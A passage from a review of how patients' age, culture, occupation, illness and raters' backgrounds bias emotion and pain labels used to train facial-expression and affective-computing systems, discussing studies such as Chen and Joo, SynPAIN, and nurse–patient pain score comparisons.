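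Some age differences seem to be in the behaviour itself. *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* describes research in which older adults showed sadness mainly by lowering their heads, while younger adults also lowered their brows. When people relived sad or angry episodes, the older ones knitted their brows more, without a corresponding difference in what they felt. But people born in different decades may have learned different habits, and only studies that follow several generations over time could separate this from the effects of ageing.

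Lautenbacher and colleagues cite earlier research showing that age has little effect on how people express pain. If that's right, the main risk for older patients is that a system misreads their resting face. A system with a fixed threshold would wrongly detect pain in calm older faces, while one that learned to ignore lines around the eyes and mouth might miss real pain.

### Culture and negative emotions

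Display rules are learned norms about which feelings to show and to whom. Hama and Koeda (2023), in *Characteristics of healthy Japanese young adults*, cite earlier findings that Japanese people suppress their expressions more than Westerners do, and that Japanese men do so more than Japanese women. In one of these studies, American students showed disgust during very stressful films, while Japanese students concealed their feelings. Hama and Koeda give no figure for the difference, and their own experiment tested how well people recognise expressions.

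Psychologists disagree about what display rules act on. According to basic-emotion theory, which Paul Ekman developed, people everywhere share a small set of emotions, such as anger and disgust, each with its own typical expression. People learn from their culture when to hide or exaggerate these expressions. Constructionists argue that emotions are built from ingredients that aren't specific to any one emotion, such as bodily sensations, and are shaped by culture, past experience and the situation. If so, there may be no standard expression of disgust for people to hide or exaggerate.

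If basic-emotion theorists are right, the same rules for labelling emotions from facial movements can work for everybody, and the remaining problem is people who mask their feelings. If constructionists are right, rules based on North American faces could also mislabel people elsewhere who are hiding nothing. In *Emotionally adaptive support*, a review of mental-health applications, Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025) write that the dominant opinion today is that emotions are not entirely universal. They add that developers still favour Ekman's categories because these are clear and cheap to label.

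Hughson, Javadi and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild*, compared expressions of contempt, anger and disgust in 257 short YouTube clips (108 North American, 75 Persian and 74 Filipino). Three people from the same culture labelled each clip, and the team kept a label if at least two agreed. OpenFace then scored the facial movements in each frame.

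The average strength of nearly every movement that textbooks associate with the three emotions differed significantly between the cultures. Exceptions included nose wrinkling in disgust, which was similar in the Persian and Filipino clips, and upper-lip raising in contempt, which was similar in the North American and Filipino clips.

The size of the differences can be calculated from the published test statistics. With three groups, the share of variation associated with culture is 2F / (2F + d), where F is the test statistic and d is the number of frames minus three. The largest effect was for brow lowering in contempt, where F was 1,586 and d was 8,570, so the share was 3,172 / 11,742, or 27%. The smallest was about 4%, for upper-lip raising. The significance tests greatly overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every frame as a separate observation. The 8,573 frames of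 contempt came from at most 97 clips, and neighbouring frames of one face are nearly identical.

The team also trained a program to tell the three emotions apart from the facial movements, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Training and testing on the same culture gave an accuracy of 66% for North American clips, 39% for Filipino clips and 37% for Persian clips. Training on another culture's clips gave similar accuracies for the Filipino and Persian clips, between 30% and 40%. The movements OpenFace measured barely separated the three emotions in the Filipino and Persian clips, even for a program trained on the same culture.

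Hughson and colleagues suggest that Persian and Filipino people suppress negative emotions or express them through other channels. A Persian annotator cited hand gestures, and people in the Filipino disgust clips often looked away, but the program could use neither cue. A simpler explanation is that the clips came from different kinds of sources. Most of the North American clips came from reality television, talk shows and video blogs, while the others came mainly from scripted series and films. Disgust in the North American clips was more often a reaction to unpleasant food, while in the Persian and Filipino clips it was more often moral disapproval of a person. The study can't show how much of the difference between the three sets of clips is due to culture, and it doesn't concern patients.

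### Occupation

Some jobs teach people to control which feelings they show. A soldier may learn to hide pain and fear, and a nurse or care worker may spend years looking calm and friendly even on bad days. It is reasonable to expect them to keep these habits when they become patients.

The survey by Liu and colleagues cites the MAFW database when it mentions occupation, but *MAFW* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers no evidence that occupation affects the emotion people show. It never mentions the occupations of the people in its 10,045 video clips, which come from films, television dramas, talk shows, news and other online video. Liu, Wang and colleagues report only one demographic detail, gender, which they estimated with software, and they state that they did not differentiate by gender, race, geography or age when collecting the data. Many of the people in the clips are presumably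 actors, whose work involves performing emotion, but the paper doesn't compare them with anyone else.

There is therefore very little clinical evidence for the survey's claim. A proper test would record each patient's occupation and compare, say, soldiers and civilians who have the same injury and report the same pain. It would also have to match them for age and sex, since the soldiers are likely to be younger and to include more men than a typical group of patients. Even then, soldiers might report less pain than they feel as well as show less of it, and matching on reported pain would then hide part of the effect.

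### Illness

Some illnesses change expression directly. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a person's face can look blank whatever they feel. People with schizophrenia or severe depression may show little emotion in the face or voice, which psychiatrists call flattened affect. Autistic people may express feelings in ways that others find hard to read. A developer can't work out from these standard clinical descriptions how far a score would be off for a particular patient. Medicines can also alter how patients express emotion, as Schlicher and colleagues point out.

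*Affective Computing for Late-Life Mood and Cognitive Disorders* (Smith, Storch and colleagues, 2021) summarises a four-week treatment trial in which 105 depressed adults gave speech samples through an automated telephone system. People with more severe depression spoke more slowly and paused for a larger share of the time, and their pauses varied more in length. The pauses became shorter in patients who improved. In those who didn't, the voice changed less or in the opposite direction.

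A change in speech or expression caused by illness can help or mislead a model, depending on what the model is meant to predict. Slow speech and long pauses help a model screen for depression, but they can mislead one that estimates pain or momentary sadness, because they may be there all day whatever the patient feels at the time. Similarly, in a patient with both Parkinson's disease and arthritis, a still face is a sign of Parkinson's and can hide pain from the arthritis.

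Facial signs of pain vary widely among people with dementia. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* analysed assessments made with a technology-based pain tool. In 1,712 episodes of high pain, the most common facial movement was raised cheeks, which appeared in 39.7%. Tightened eyelids appeared in 39.2% and closed eyes in 35.4%. Raised cheeks also appeared in 24.3% of the 20,482 episodes of low pain. A rule based on raised cheeks alone would miss about 60% of the high-pain episodes and wrongly flag nearly 5,000 low-pain ones. These figures don't measure how much of the variation is due to dementia, since people without it also differ in how they show pain.

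People with the same diagnosis can also differ widely. *Facial Affective Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder Indicating Two Different Clusters* divided 29 hospital patients into two groups by their facial behaviour. The 20 patients in one group showed more than twice as much facial activity as the nine in the other, and about three to four times as much anger, contempt and disgust. The grouping method is designed to find clusters, so finding two is weak evidence for two types of patient. But the patients varied so much that a single correction for everyone with this diagnosis seems unwise.

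### How participants change what an experiment elicits

Some stress and emotion datasets take their labels from the stimulus, as BioVid does with its heat levels. WESAD labels recordings made during a standard stress test as "stress", regardless of how each person reacted.

*Translating Emotions to Annotations* (Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) looked at what participants bring to such an experiment. At an institute in Delhi, 37 healthy people aged 18 to 33 each watched eight virtual-reality videos, rated their feelings after every one and then gave an interview. Sensors on their fingers measured skin conductance and pulse.

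In the interviews, participants who considered themselves emotionally stable described weaker reactions, and some chose not to react. One said of a video, "I know this is sad, but I won't cry over it". Past experience also mattered. A participant with a friend in the army was saddened by a war scene, while another felt detached because the Second World War was long over. One felt close to the earthquake victims in a video from Nepal because they lived nearby, whereas participants felt more distant from people in Ukraine. Tiredness, the previous video and curiosity about the headset also affected responses. These accounts explain why one clip can produce different feelings, but they don't measure how strongly culture or personality affects them.

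Participants' ratings changed with the type of video and differed clearly between pleasant and unpleasant videos, but average skin conductance and heart-rate variability did not differ significantly between types. A model trained on those signals to predict the type of video would have had little to learn from in these two measures.

Of the 37 participants, 17 had signs of psychological distress in the week before the experiment, but their bodily signals did not differ significantly from the others'. The signals also did not differ significantly between people with high and low agreeableness or extraversion. The team did find differences for conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, each in only some of the measures. These differences need to be confirmed in another study, because the researchers ran many comparisons and some of the groups were very small. Only five people had low openness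 scores.

The type of stimulus also affects how pain shows on the face. In the *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, people showed less cheek raising and nose wrinkling during laser pain than during pressure pain. Posed pain had more brow lowering and eyelid tightening than real pain. Both movements count towards the PSPI, so a system trained on actors may be calibrated to stronger grimaces than patients produce.

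Researchers can adjust a stimulus to each participant. In the heat study that Lautenbacher and colleagues used, the painful temperature was three degrees Celsius above each person's pain threshold. This accounts for differences in when heat starts to hurt, but three extra degrees may still hurt some people more than others.

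## How a patient's apparent race, age and sex change the rating of the same expression

*Unmasking LAION-5B* found that, in a huge collection of web images, men were overrepresented among faces labeled angry or disgusted, and women among those labeled happy. These counts can't separate biased labels from real differences, so researchers have to compare people making the same expression.

Researchers can keep the expression constant across patients by measuring the facial movements in existing photographs and comparing only faces whose movements match. They can also edit a photograph so that the same grimace appears on a face with a different skin tone or age.

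### Faces matched by muscle movement

Chen and Joo matched faces statistically, comparing the labels given to people with the same action units in three collections of web photographs and two sets of posed ones. They took a random sample of 38,889 hand-labelled images from AffectNet. OpenFace recorded whether the cheeks and lip corners were raised, and a second program estimated each person's sex with 94.5% accuracy.

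| Movements OpenFace found | Men labelled "happy" | Women labelled "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.6% | 12.5% |
| Raised cheeks only (AU6) | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| Raised lip corners only (AU12) | 60.8% | 72.5% |
| Both | 77.8% | 86.0% |

The third row covers smiles that involve the mouth but not the cheeks. Out of 1,000 men with this smile, 608 would be labeled "happy", compared with 725 out of 1,000 women. If the labels were unbiased and the measurement perfect, the two numbers would differ only by chance, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand samples. Of the other two web collections, ExpW had a similar gap (663 men and 770 women per 1,000) and RAF-DB had a smaller one (822 and 868).

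For anger, the gap was reversed. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, raters labelled 28.7% of the men "angry" but only 11.2% of the women. This comparison is looser than the one for happiness. Chen and Joo define anger by four movements, which can combine in 16 ways. Many combinations had too few faces to test, so Chen and Joo matched faces on one movement at a time, and two faces with lowered brows could still differ around the eyes and mouth. OpenFace was also less accurate on men's brows than on women's (85.4% and 92.8%) until they set a separate threshold for each sex. They had no expert coding to check two of the other movements, including tightened eyelids. These measurement problems matter for pain research because lowered brows and tightened eyelids both count towards the PSPI.

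The posed photographs showed no significant gap for either emotion. Chen and Joo think this is because experts vet such sets carefully, while untrained people label web images. But the posed sets are small. In one of them, the Chicago Face Database, 38.3% of the men and 48.7% of the women with only raised lip corners had the label "happy". That gap is almost as large as AffectNet's, but with so few photographs it could be due to chance.

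Chen and Joo also compared age groups, using ages estimated by software. Among AffectNet faces with only raised lip corners, the label was "happy" for 74.6% of people under 20, 69.7% of those aged 20 to 39, 59.9% of those aged 40 to 59 and 52.5% of older people. They found no consistent pattern by race. The same smile was labeled "happy" on 65.7% of Asian, 69.3% of Black and 68.3% of White faces, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a review of bias in expression datasets, cites a separate study that also identified gender and age as the strongest influences on emotion labels. However, Chen and Joo's sample was about two-thirds White, and they tested race only for happiness, so their result doesn't show whether race affects how raters label anger or pain.

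### Errors in the measuring software

Chen and Joo argue that because OpenFace is equally accurate for men and women, any remaining gap must come from the raters. This doesn't follow if women in the photographs smile more often. Suppose 360 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are smiling, and software correctly classifies 90% of the smiling faces and 90% of the non-smiling faces in each group. It marks 388 women as smiling, of whom 324 really are, and 260 men, of whom 180 really are. Raters who label every real smile "happy" and nothing else would give that label to 84% of the women marked as smiling and 69% of the men. The labels would fail the test even though the raters had made no mistakes.

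AffectNet resembles this example. Judging from Chen and Joo's percentages, OpenFace found raised lip corners on about 39% of the women and 27% of the men. The example probably exaggerates the problem, since software is most likely to err on faint smiles, which raters might also call happy. RAF-DB gives better evidence of real bias. There, the same calculation gives nearly equal shares (about 29% of women and 27% of men), yet raters labelled 89% of the women with raised lip corners "happy", compared with 81% of the men. So raters are probably biased towards seeing happiness in women, but less than the 12-point gap in AffectNet suggests.

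This error could also explain part of the contrast with posed photographs. In KDEF, one of the posed sets, everyone made the same series of expressions, so men and women smiled equally often.

The evidence for the age result is weaker, because Chen and Joo checked OpenFace's accuracy only by sex. In the Korean study by Ko and colleagues, the same software gave higher scores for raised lip corners to older adults with neutral faces than to younger ones. If OpenFace mistakes folds around the mouth for smiles, more of the smiles it detected in AffectNet are false for older faces than for younger ones, and raters were right not to label those older faces happy.

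Software can also fail before it measures anything. The *SynPAIN* team ran a commercial program, FaceReader 9.1, on all 10,710 of its computer-generated images and counted how often it failed to find a face:

| Apparent race or ethnicity | Failures on neutral faces | Failures on faces in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 3.6% |
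| East Asian | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The program also failed more often on old faces than on young ones (6.8% and 1.2%) and on men than on women (6.6% and 2.0%). A researcher who used it to match faces would lose almost a third of the Black faces in pain before comparing them. If the lost faces had the strongest grimaces, the remaining Black faces would appear to show less pain than the full set.

The audit is limited because it counted undetected faces, not errors in scoring muscle movements, and it didn't test OpenFace. The image generator may also have drawn more extreme pain on some groups than on others, which would make their faces harder to detect.

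### The same face with a different skin tone or age

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, edited faces instead of matching them. They started with 100 photographs from a digital pain-management company, showing Black and White people with pained expressions. The people looked either 18 to 34 or at least 55. The researchers used the kind of software that makes deepfakes to create three more versions of each photograph: one with a different skin tone, one with a different age, and one with both changed. They left the shape of the nose and mouth alone because changing it might have altered the grimace. All 400 pictures were in greyscale.

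The team then checked the edits with software that locates points on the face, and found that these points did not shift significantly between versions. Neither the raters nor a deepfake detector identified the edited pictures as fakes.

The raters were 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a US platform for paid online tasks, and 1,200 Chinese people on Credamo, a similar platform. Each picture received an average of five ratings on Mechanical Turk and three on Credamo. Raters scored the six action units in the PSPI formula rather than pain itself, and the researchers calculated the total.

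| Version of the face | Mean PSPI, US platform | Mean PSPI, Chinese platform |
|---|---|---|
| Older, lighter skin | 12.04 | 10.89 |
| Younger, lighter skin | 11.81 | 10.32 |
| Older, darker skin | 11.09 | 9.79 |
| Younger, darker skin | 10.58 | 9.33 |

On average, the lighter-skinned versions scored 1.09 points (about 10%) higher on the US platform and 1.04 points (about 11%) higher on the Chinese one. The older versions scored 3% and 5% higher than the younger ones. Since each set of four pictures came from one photograph, differences in actual pain can't explain these gaps.

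The experiment also casts doubt on using human-scored action units as a neutral measure, because the scores for individual movements changed with skin tone. Chen and Joo suggested that a person's sex has little influence on action-unit scores because coders look at one small area of the face, whereas people judging an emotion look at the whole face. The experiment's raters had passed only a short screening test, so certified coders might not show the same effect.

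Raters gave the lighter-skinned versions higher scores for lowered brows, tightened eyelids and wrinkled noses, but tended to give the darker-skinned versions higher scores for raised cheeks and raised upper lips. If raters had simply assumed that Black people feel less pain, they would probably have given the darker-skinned versions lower scores for every movement. Another possible cause is that fine lines on the brow and nose stand out less on darker skin in a greyscale picture. The check on facial points wouldn't detect this because a wrinkle can fade without any point moving. Similarly, editing a face to look older adds lines that an untrained rater could mistake for muscle movement.

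Nobody has tested this explanation on these pictures. If it is right, the labels are still biased, but better lighting and colour video would reduce the bias more than training raters about prejudice would.

The editing may also have contributed. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan don't report how many of the original faces were White. If most were, most of the darker faces in the experiment were edited, and any softening of the expression by the software would look like racial bias.

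It is also unclear how well the results apply to clinics. A nurse sees a moving face in colour and usually knows something about the patient, while these raters saw a single greyscale still. People infer race from more than skin tone, and the team deliberately made hairstyles more neutral. The expressions were also extreme, with an average score of around 11, far above almost every frame in the shoulder archive. A one-point difference matters little at 11, but it could decide whether a frame with a faint expression counts as "pain" or "no pain". The experiment doesn't show whether the gap is as large for faint expressions.

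### Judgements of how much pain a face shows

Psychologists more often ask raters how much pain someone is in than how far each muscle has moved. *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (Dildine, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 965 people in the United States. The studies used computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women, with the same movements in each group. In the first four studies, each participant saw faces from only one group, at 12 strengths of expression from neutral to extreme. Participants decided whether each face was in pain and, if so, how much.

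Participants reported more pain as the facial movements became stronger. Across the four studies, neither the race nor the sex of the face consistently affected whether they saw pain or how intense they thought it was. Dildine and colleagues had expected participants to attribute more pain to White people and men.

In the fifth study, participants could choose from a list of emotions as well as pain. They labeled the pain expressions "pain" only 7.2% of the time and "anger" 70% of the time. Participants in the earlier studies, who were first asked whether the face was in pain, said yes about half the time. The options on a rating form can therefore change the labels far more than the race of the face did in these studies. Participants in the fifth study also rated the expressions of White faces as slightly more intense across all emotions (4.50 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 0 to 7),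 but the difference was no longer significant in a second analysis that accounted for the strength of the expression.

The study may have found no effect because its faces had no hair and looked artificial, which could have weakened any reaction to race or sex. Participants also saw the same kind of face 36 times and may have adjusted their scale to it. They could then have given its strongest grimace a high score even if they would have scored the same grimace differently on another kind of face.

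Ceccarelli, Bagnis and colleagues (2024), in *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability*, found a racial gap with more realistic pictures. They showed 68 Italian medical students ten-second clips in which a photograph of a neutral face gradually changed into one of a face in pain. The students stopped each clip when they saw pain, then rated its intensity and how likely they would be to treat it. On average, they stopped clips of White faces after 4.1 seconds and clips of Black faces after 4.4. They also rated White faces as showing more pain (5.84 out of 10, versus 5.15 for Black faces) and were more inclined to treat that pain (5.25 versus 4.68).

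However, the expressions may not have been equal to begin with. The photographs came from the Delaware Pain Database, whose earlier raters had given the chosen White faces an average pain score of 4.35 and the Black ones 3.71. Ceccarelli and colleagues regarded this difference as minimal because it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). But with so few faces, a test can easily miss a real difference, and the gap in the earlier ratings is nearly as large as the gap in the students' ratings. The earlier raters may have had a racial bias too, so we can't tell from their scores which faces really showed more pain. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the students judged the same expression differently.

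In China, Liu, Chuang and Wang (2024) asked 162 Chinese adults to rate 48 photographs of Black, White and East Asian people from the same database for *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*. They adjusted the ratings statistically for the facial movements in each photograph and for how clearly it showed pain rather than another emotion. On a scale from 0 to 10, observers rated pain 1.48 points higher in Black faces and 0.97 points higher in White faces than in East Asian faces. Ratings of Black and White faces did not differ significantly.

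Observers also thought that the Black people in the photographs needed more medication than the East Asian people, as expected from the higher pain ratings. But when the researchers compared cases with equal perceived pain, observers were slightly less inclined to give medication to Black people than to East Asian people, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale. This result was borderline statistically significant and needs confirmation, but it shows why a pain score and a treatment decision are different labels. A dataset could be biased in favour of a group in one and against it in the other.

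*An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding* (Stopyn, Hadjistavropoulos and Loucks, 2020) compared pain ratings for younger and older patients. In the study, 164 students watched 30 silent videos of patients during physiotherapy examinations. Ten patients were young adults, ten were at least 65 without dementia, and ten were at least 65 with dementia. Trained coders had scored the videos for pain movements, and the average scores did not differ significantly between the groups. But the students rated the older patients' pain higher than the younger patients', and gave the highest ratings to those with dementia. Their ratings also followed the coders' scores less closely for older faces.

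This agrees with the edited photographs, where older versions also scored higher. Matching group averages is a weaker control than editing one face, because ten videos per group are too few to rule out a modest difference in expression. The students may also have been partly right, since coders score only certain movements and the patients with dementia may have been in more pain than those scores suggest. A rater who correctly allows for this would still fail a test that requires the same label for the same movements.

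### The patient's sex

Results for sex are even less consistent. Dildine and colleagues found no reliable effect of sex on pain ratings, and neither did the Chinese study. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan did not edit the apparent sex of the faces they used, so they did not test its effect. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, about 1,200 physicians rated women's pain slightly higher than men's, by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference came mainly from the female physicians.

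*Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, a systematic review, reports that gender influenced how students perceived pain in eight of nine studies. In two of the eight, students gave women lower ratings than men in otherwise identical cases. In the one study that found no effect, students watched a video of a child whose sex wasn't apparent, and the researchers changed only the child's name. This unusually strict control kept the expression exactly the same, but a name may be too weak a cue to trigger the stereotypes that a face or voice would.

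Raters can also be less accurate about one sex without consistently rating it higher or lower. In *Adult judgments of children's pain and fear during venipuncture*, adults judged the pain of children having a needle inserted into a vein. Their judgements matched the boys' own ratings 35% of the time and the girls' 26% of the time. They both overestimated and underestimated girls' pain more often than boys'. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a dataset could have equal mean scores for boys and girls but less accurate labels for girls. These were real children with different expressions, so the girls' faces may have been harder to read.

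### Why the results differ

One proposed cause is that people expect some groups to feel less pain. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) tested this by showing participants a photograph of a Black or White person and asking how much pain that person would feel in 18 situations, such as slamming a hand in a car door. The 240 White participants expected the Black person to feel less pain, by about half a standard deviation. A group of 35 Black participants had the same expectation.

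Forty-three nurses and nursing students did too, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included the 13 people they had removed for guessing the study's purpose.

In another experiment, Trawalter and colleagues blended a Black and a White face into one and told some participants that the person was Black and others that the person was White. Those who thought the person was Black expected them to feel less pain, although all participants of the same sex saw the same picture. This is good evidence that beliefs about a person's race, and not just the appearance of their face, change how much pain people expect them to feel. But participants were imagining future pain, and none of them rated a face that was showing it.

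Expecting someone to be tough could raise or lower a pain rating. A rater who thinks someone feels little pain may dismiss a grimace, but could also conclude that the pain must be severe to make a tough person grimace. In the Chinese study, observers gave East Asian faces the lowest ratings, even though they thought East Asian people were less willing to report pain. That belief might have led them to take a visible grimace more seriously. Liu, Chuang and Wang suggest that the expressions seemed exaggerated because observers expected East Asian people to hide pain. Their questionnaire doesn't support this well, since none of the beliefs it measured explained the gap in pain ratings between Black and East Asian faces.

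There is little evidence that hostility towards Black people is the main cause of the bias. In the first of Trawalter and colleagues' experiments, neither stated attitudes nor a test of automatic associations predicted who showed it. Ceccarelli and colleagues gave their medical students a similar association test, and adjusting for the scores did not change the results. The evidence also doesn't favour a simple preference for one's own group. Black participants also expected Black people to feel less pain, Chinese observers rated East Asian faces lowest, and Dildine and colleagues found no consistent difference between ratings of same-race and other-race faces.

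Trawalter and colleagues instead point to social status. In one experiment, participants thought the Black person had led a harder life, and those who thought so expected less pain. After the researchers accounted for perceived hardship, race no longer predicted expected pain. In another experiment, with 245 people, they described the person in the photograph as the participant's subordinate, colleague or boss. Participants expected a subordinate to feel less pain than a boss from a staple through the hand, whether the person was Black or White. The difference became only marginally significant when the researchers included participants who had failed the study's checks. Status therefore has the most direct experimental support of any explanation, but the experiments concern expected pain, and the effect was small.

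Beliefs about the body may affect treatment more than they affect pain ratings. Observers in the Chinese study who thought that Black people recover faster than East Asian people were less inclined to give Black people medication at the same level of perceived pain. Adding this belief to the statistical model reduced the difference in medication only from 0.18 to 0.17 points, so it explains very little of the difference, although Liu, Chuang and Wang conclude that it is a partial explanation.

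They also suggest that bias against Black people in pain may be specific to the societies where earlier researchers studied it, since their Chinese observers rated Black and White faces alike. But the Chinese crowdworkers who scored edited faces gave darker-skinned versions lower scores, by almost the same margin as workers on the US platform. The observers, however, judged how much pain a person felt, while the crowdworkers judged how far muscles had moved in a greyscale picture. If lines in darker skin are harder to see, the crowdworkers could have scored the movements lower without sharing any American stereotype about pain. Repeating the edited-face experiment in colour, and asking for both kinds of rating, would help to separate the effects of visibility from those of raters' beliefs.

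## How a rater's background, profession and habits change the label

Suppose a patient rates her pain 8 out of 10 and a nurse watching her writes down 5.7. Nurses in general may score such patients 1.5 points too low. This nurse may also score half a point lower than her colleagues do, a difference called rater severity. The last 0.3 points may be drift, meaning that her standard has moved since the morning because she has just seen several people with mild pain.

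If ten nurses scored the same patient, their individual severities would mostly cancel out, and the average would be close to 6.5. The 1.5 points that all nurses share would remain, however many nurses took part. Drift cancels out only if the nurses see patients in different orders.

### Raters' age, sex and culture

*Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (Ding, You and colleagues, 2022) compared sentiment ratings from different groups of crowdworkers. The team recruited 1,034 people in the United States to re-rate 500 short clips of people giving opinions on YouTube, taken from the widely used MOSEI dataset. After removing incomplete and rushed work, they kept 886 raters. Each rater scored 30 items from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive), and each item received about 15 ratings. Some items were full clips, and others contained only the text, sound or picture.

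Older raters gave slightly more positive scores. The difference was 0.0045 points per year of age, so a 60-year-old would score a clip about 0.18 points higher than a 20-year-old on a scale that spans six points. Women's ratings differed from other raters' by about 0.07 points. The team found no clear effect of ethnicity on its own.

These differences are small, but the paper is better known for finding that changing the raters can move a program's measured accuracy by more than 4.5 percentage points. Ding and colleagues took three programs trained on the original MOSEI labels and tested them against the new ratings. They divided the raters into 16 groups by age and sex, then used a computer search to find the mixes of groups whose labels were most and least like the original ones. They also tried a mix that matched the US population.

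| Program | Accuracy, most similar mix | Accuracy, US population mix | Accuracy, least similar mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |
| MAG-BERT | 75.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| MAG-XLNet | 76.6% | 75.4% | 72.9% |

The programs' answers were the same in every column, and only the labels changed. The largest gap, 4.9 points for MulT, is between the best and worst mixes the search found. Moving from the most similar mix to one that resembles the US population lowered scores by 0 to 1.2 points, which is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary change of raters.

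Even the worst case may overstate the effect of demographics. Each clip had 15 ratings and there were 16 groups, so the average group supplied fewer than one rating per clip. When a mix gives a lot of weight to a rare group, such as men over 50, many labels depend on one or two people, which makes them noisier regardless of those people's demographics.

Before the study's team deliberately recruited more men, older people and people of colour, 79% of the ratings came from women and 85% from people aged 30 or younger. Most patients with chronic pain or dementia are much older. But the clips showed healthy people reviewing films and other things, so the age effect may be larger or smaller for patients.

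Culture is harder to study. In psychology, "in-group advantage" is the idea that people read emotion more accurately in members of their own culture. Testing it requires raters from at least two cultures who all judge people from both. Hughson and colleagues compared North American, Persian and Filipino clips, but only raters from the same culture labeled each clip, so the labels can't show whether outsiders would have done worse.

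In the experiment with edited faces, crowdworkers in the United States and China scored the same pictures. The Chinese workers' PSPI scores were about 1.3 points lower on average, a larger difference than the one between scores for faces with lighter and darker skin. But the two groups used different platforms and languages, and none of the faces were East Asian, so the experiment can't test for an in-group advantage.

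Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about them. The two groups had grown up and trained in different countries, so the disagreement may have come from what they learned in medical school. Psychiatrists later introduced explicit criteria and structured interviews to reduce such disagreements.

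### Patients' scores and clinicians' scores

Clinicians usually give lower pain scores than their patients. *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department* (Modanloo, Abdollahi and Behnampour, 2011) compared scores from 100 patients and 36 nurses at a hospital in Gorgan, Iran. The patients' average was 8.24 out of 10 and the nurses' was 6.77. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from physicians and 77 emergency patients at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* (Ahlers, van Gulik and colleagues, 2008) studied an intensive care unit in the Netherlands where 75 of 113 patients could report their own pain.

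| Setting | Measure | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage, Iran | Mean score | 9.13 | 7.60 (nurses) |
| Emergency clinical area, Iran | Mean score | 7.36 | 5.94 (nurses) |
| Emergency department, Saudi Arabia | Mean score | 7.0 | 6.3 (physicians) |
| Intensive care, Netherlands | Share of scores that were 4 or higher | 33% | 18% (nurses) |

In Iran, one set of nurses scored the patients at triage and different nurses scored them again in the clinical area. The gap was almost the same both times (1.53 and 1.42 points), which suggests that it was common among the nurses and not due to a few very strict ones.

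Correcting for severity by adding 1.5 points to every nurse's score would fix the average, but individual scores would still be inaccurate because the patients would stay in the same order. The correlation between nurses' and patients' scores was 0.61 at triage and only 0.37 in the clinical area, so the nurses there often disagreed with the patients about who was in more pain.

In the Saudi data, the average scores of patients and physicians differed by only 0.7 points because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Physicians scored 70% of the patients too low, 17% too high and 13% exactly right. Where physicians scored too low, patients averaged 8.2 and physicians 5.9, a gap of 2.3 points. In the 23 cases where they scored too high, patients averaged 4.1 and physicians 7.2, a gap of 3.1 points.

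Some of the patients' scores may also be wrong. Of those 23 patients, 21 described their pain as unbearable, yet their average score was only 4.1. The average rose to 5.4 after treatment, although 22 of them said the treatment had been sufficient. Some may have swapped the "before" and "after" scores on the online form or misread the scale. If so, the physicians underestimated pain by more than 0.7 points on average.

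Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that the physicians were probably more objective than the patients, because every patient whose pain they had underestimated improved after treatment. This argument is weak, because someone who starts at 8.2 has a lot of room to improve, and relief from a painkiller doesn't show that the pain was mild. Still, a gap between two people's scores doesn't prove that either is wrong. A doctor who has treated severe burns may reserve a 10 for them, while a patient who has otherwise been healthy may give a 10 to the worst pain they have felt.

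How long a rater spends with the patient may matter as much as profession. In the Dutch unit, nurses caring for the patients came within one point of the patient's own score 73% of the time and matched it exactly 42% of the time. Two researchers, both pharmacy trainees who had watched the patient for about a minute, came within one point 58% of the time and matched the score exactly 19% of the time.

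The two researchers' ratings were within one point of each other for 94% of patients, and their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.71. They agreed far more with each other than with the patients, which suggests that they shared some errors.

The nurses probably also used information that a camera can't record. The researchers scored ventilated patients on a scale based on their faces, arm movements and tolerance of the ventilator, and 68% of those scores were the lowest possible. The nurses scored the same group's pain as zero in only 5% of their observations. Ahlers and colleagues think the nurses drew on what they had seen over the previous hours. If a developer used the nurses' scores to label one-minute videos, a model would have to predict pain from recordings that often showed no sign of it.

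### Whether experience lowers ratings

A common explanation for clinicians' low pain scores is that they see so much suffering that ordinary pain stops looking serious. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, cite earlier research in which underestimation appears during medical school and grows with long experience. They tested the idea in Geneva on 30 people outside medicine and 90 medical students, split equally between years 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. Everyone rated the pain in short videos of faces.

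The most senior students rated pain lower than the first- and second-year students, as the theory predicts, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people outside medicine. The first- and second-year students were the unusual group, with higher ratings than both. Perhaps people who have just chosen a medical career are especially attentive to pain, and this wears off. But the team compared different students rather than following the same ones through their training, so the younger group may have been different from the start.

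In a second experiment, 26 senior students and 26 people outside medicine rated similar videos while in a brain scanner. Their ratings again did not differ significantly. Activity in two brain regions that respond to other people's pain was less closely related to the students' ratings than to the other group's. That could be an early sign of reduced sensitivity, but a dataset would contain only the ratings.

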